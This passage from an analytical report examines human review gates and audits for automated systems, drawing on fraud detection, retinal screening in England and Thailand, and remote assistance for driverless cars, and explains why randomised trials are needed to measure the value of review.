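Here η is the share of fraud that an analyst would catch, *V*_A is the value of fraud the system approves, *V*_L is the value of legitimate transactions it blocks, γ is the harm from blocking a legitimate transaction as a fraction of the transaction's value, and *V*_B is the value of fraud the system blocks. The numerator is the net loss from replacing analysts with automatic decisions, and the denominator is the number of reviews saved.

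The earlier break-even formula compares a gate with an ungated model, so the gate is worthwhile when reviews cost *less* than *c*\*, but Deng compares partial automation with full review, so partial automation is worthwhile when reviews cost *more*. The average break-even costs on the three datasets were 0.0150, 0.000172 and 0.0067, on a compressed value scale where the average transaction is worth 1.

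Deng did not test an ungated policy, but the published counts allow a rough comparison with approving every payment. About 3.7% of the online payments in the test period were fraudulent. Under Deng's policy, analysts review 24.1% of payments. Fraud that the system approves makes up about 1.2% of all payments, which leaves 2.5% for the analysts to catch. If analysts never err and every fraud costs the same, the policy costs less than approving every payment as long as a review costs less than about 10% of the cost of a missed fraud. It costs less than reviewing every payment if a review costs more than about 1.5% of the cost of a missed fraud.

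On the card data, where 0.15% of transactions were fraudulent, the corresponding range is about 0.02% to 0.3%. A company for which a review costs 5% as much as a missed fraud should therefore use the policy for online payments but approve all card transactions.

Except for the synthetic applications, these results come from real transaction records, but Deng simulated the audits and delays, and the datasets contain no decisions by analysts. The results show how much evidence a team would need, but they don't measure how well its analysts would perform.

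### Why checks cannot wait for a flag

*MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) tested the idea of reducing the number of audits by running them only when a detector flags a change in the inputs. It found that such detectors are often brittle. A policy that relies on them alone can fail "both silently and catastrophically".

The MLDemon study compared three ways of deciding when to ask an expert for a batch of labels to track a model's current accuracy. The first requests labels on a fixed schedule. The second requests them only when the detector's signal passes a threshold. The third, MLDemon, starts with a fixed schedule and lengthens the gap between batches only if the detector's signal has reliably predicted past changes in accuracy.

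The proof assumes that the data can change by at most a small amount Δ from one case to the next. The loss is the cost of labels plus the average error in estimated accuracy. In the worst case, the loss for the fixed schedule and for MLDemon shrinks roughly in proportion to Δ^(1/4), so it halves when the data change 16 times more slowly. The worst-case loss for the detector-triggered policy does not shrink as Δ falls, whatever the detector. Under concept shift, for instance, the policy may never trigger the labeling that would reveal a fall in accuracy.

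Precise tracking takes many labels even on a good schedule. In the worst case, the number of labels grows roughly in proportion to Δ/ε³, where ε is the tolerated error in the accuracy estimate, so halving ε takes about eight times as many labels.

Ginart and colleagues tested MLDemon on streams of emails, weather records and photographs of faces. In the face stream, the share of people wearing masks rose slowly and then sharply. The detector-triggered policy missed the early decline in accuracy and collected labels only near the end, while MLDemon's regular checks caught the decline. MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than the fixed schedule to reach the same precision. When the detector was misleading, MLDemon behaved almost exactly like the fixed schedule. The experiments assumed that experts answer instantly and correctly, so the savings would probably be smaller in a working review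 team.

Audits of unflagged cases therefore complement a gate, because they estimate how many errors it misses. They can also show when a system needs requalifying under READY's rules. Suppose the eye clinic audits a random 10% of the 875 scans that its model keeps. It would do about 88 extra readings and find about 4 of the 43 silent failures. If the error rate on kept scans then doubled, the next audit would find about 9 failures. Chance could explain that difference in one batch of 1,000 scans, but not if it persisted over several batches.

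Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 episodes of English diabetic eye screening in which software took over the first reading. People graded every image set the software marked positive and a random 10% of those it marked negative. The software flagged suspected disease rather than unfamiliar images, but the random audit serves the same purpose as it would with a shift detector.

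In a later comparison of eight such systems on 201,438 screening visits, the systems marked between 23% and 74% of visits positive. Adding a 10% audit of the negatives would raise the share of visits that humans review to about 31% for the system that flags the fewest and 77% for the one that flags the most. The audit adds the most work for systems that flag few visits, which save the most human review but also leave the most decisions unchecked.

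### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google tested a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of these clinics. The nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. The new system could in principle give a result in 10 minutes, but it rejected images below a quality threshold.

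*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) attributes the refusals to blur and dark areas in the images. The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans, but nurses often took photographs in poor light and screened dozens of patients an hour. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% for a later, larger study in Thailand. A range that wide would make staffing difficult even if the average were known.

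Patients bore much of the burden when the system rejected an image. The clinic told them to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean travelling and missing work. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease.

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of them every year. If a fifth of those screened had to see a specialist because their images were poor, each specialist would receive about 2,700 extra patients a year.

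The team responded by making review less burdensome and left the detector unchanged. Under a revised protocol, eye specialists looked at a refused image alongside the patient's records and referred the patient only if necessary. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, but gives no figures. In the cost model, the change lowers *c* for every refused image that a person can still read, so the same gate can be worthwhile at a lower shift frequency.

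The larger study comes closer to comparing policies. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients at nine sites. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, and a separate panel of specialists set the reference standard. The system found 91.4% of the patients whose disease threatened their sight, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who did the safety checks. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

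These results suggest that replacing the system's answer with one specialist's would not have helped the average patient. They can't show whether refusing images helped, because that would require knowing how often the system would have been wrong on those images. The published total of 2,412 also combines referrals for disease, poor images and low vision, so it does not show how many patients were referred by the quality gate.

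Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, describe advantages of the whole arrangement, such as better attendance at referrals and more efficient use of staff, as "implied but unproven". They call for a formal cost-benefit analysis.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless cars refer a decision to a remote worker when their software cannot proceed or is uncertain how to. The worker gives advice, and the software normally remains in control of the car. For example, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says a truck may request help at an unusual road closure. Some companies also let remote staff move the vehicle. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a special Waymo team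 can move a stopped vehicle after a crash or safety incident.

How often autonomous vehicles request remote help is not public. For its 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a critic of the industry's secrecy, asked seven companies for a figure, and all of them declined to give one. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, although it records every session and could presumably calculate it. May Mobility said that its numbers were changing fast and were not comparable with other companies'.

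Waymo's staffing gives a rough ceiling on the human time involved. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, or at most about 1.8 minutes of agents' time per ride. If a request takes 30 seconds, agents who were always busy would handle about 3.5 requests per ride, while agents who were busy 5% of the time would handle one request every six rides. The staffing figures are consistent with both, so they limit how much time agents could spend on review but are weak evidence of how often review happens.

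The companies gave more detail about delay, but mostly about network delay. Waymo's average one-way delay was 150 milliseconds to its American staff and 250 milliseconds to its staff in the Philippines. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to worker and 80 milliseconds from worker to car, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time a worker needs to become available, understand the scene and choose an answer, which is probably much longer. Passengers, and drivers stuck behind the car, have to wait through both delays.

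Reviewers also make mistakes here. The companies told the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, so it would act as a check on the reviewer. But the senator's report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The incident shows that the reviewer and the software can both fail in the same case, but one incident isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Working conditions may also affect reviewers' accuracy, given the evidence on fatigue. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks and a programme for managing fatigue.

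None of these sources compares the vehicles with an ungated version, and it isn't obvious what that version would do. If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, so help mainly shortens the stop. May Mobility's workers can approve driving choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, and without them the car might either keep waiting or make the risky move without approval. Each of these alternatives would need a different estimate of the loss that review prevents.

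### What field records cannot show without random assignment

A gate's records don't show what would have happened to reviewed cases without review. The cases left to the model are easier, so they can't serve as a comparison group. Comparing results before and after a gate is introduced mixes its effect with the effects of everything else that changed, such as cameras, staff or patients.

Sometimes an operator can avoid the problem by recording both the model's answer and the reviewer's. An eye clinic could run its model on every flagged scan, hide the output from the specialist, and later compare both answers with the final diagnosis. Whether the patient has the disease does not depend on who reads the scan, so this would measure *e*_F and *h* directly. The Thai system could also have stored hidden answers for the images it refused.

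Operational records are less useful when the decision affects what happens next. If a bank blocks a transaction, no customer disputes it later, and the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. If a car stops to request help, its record doesn't show how the drive would have gone had it continued. To estimate the effect of review on such outcomes, an operator has to choose at random which cases to review, at least where it is safe enough either to review a case or not to.

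Such a trial can leave out unflagged cases, because gated and ungated systems treat them alike. In the clinic's example, the model is wrong on 33.6% of flagged scans and specialists on 8%. Randomising only flagged scans would require about 36 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the clinic would get that many from fewer than 600 incoming scans. Randomising whole scanning sessions and counting errors on all scans would require at least 1,000 scans in each group. Crashes are much rarer than misread scans, so a trial of remote assistance that counted crashes would have to be far larger.

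Randomising individual cases does not capture effects that spread between them. Reviewing one case can delay another or tire the person who handles it. To measure these effects, an operator would have to assign whole clinics, teams or weeks to one policy or the other, which takes more time and data.

Randomized trials of deployed systems are possible. Retinal Physician cites one that assigned young people with diabetes to either AI eye screening at the point of care or standard referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. The trial tested immediate screening, not a gate, but the 22% figure matters for any gate that refers patients elsewhere. If only 22% of the patients refused by a system like the Thai one reached a specialist, a detector that flagged 70% of the cases needing review would get only about 15% of those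 cases reviewed.
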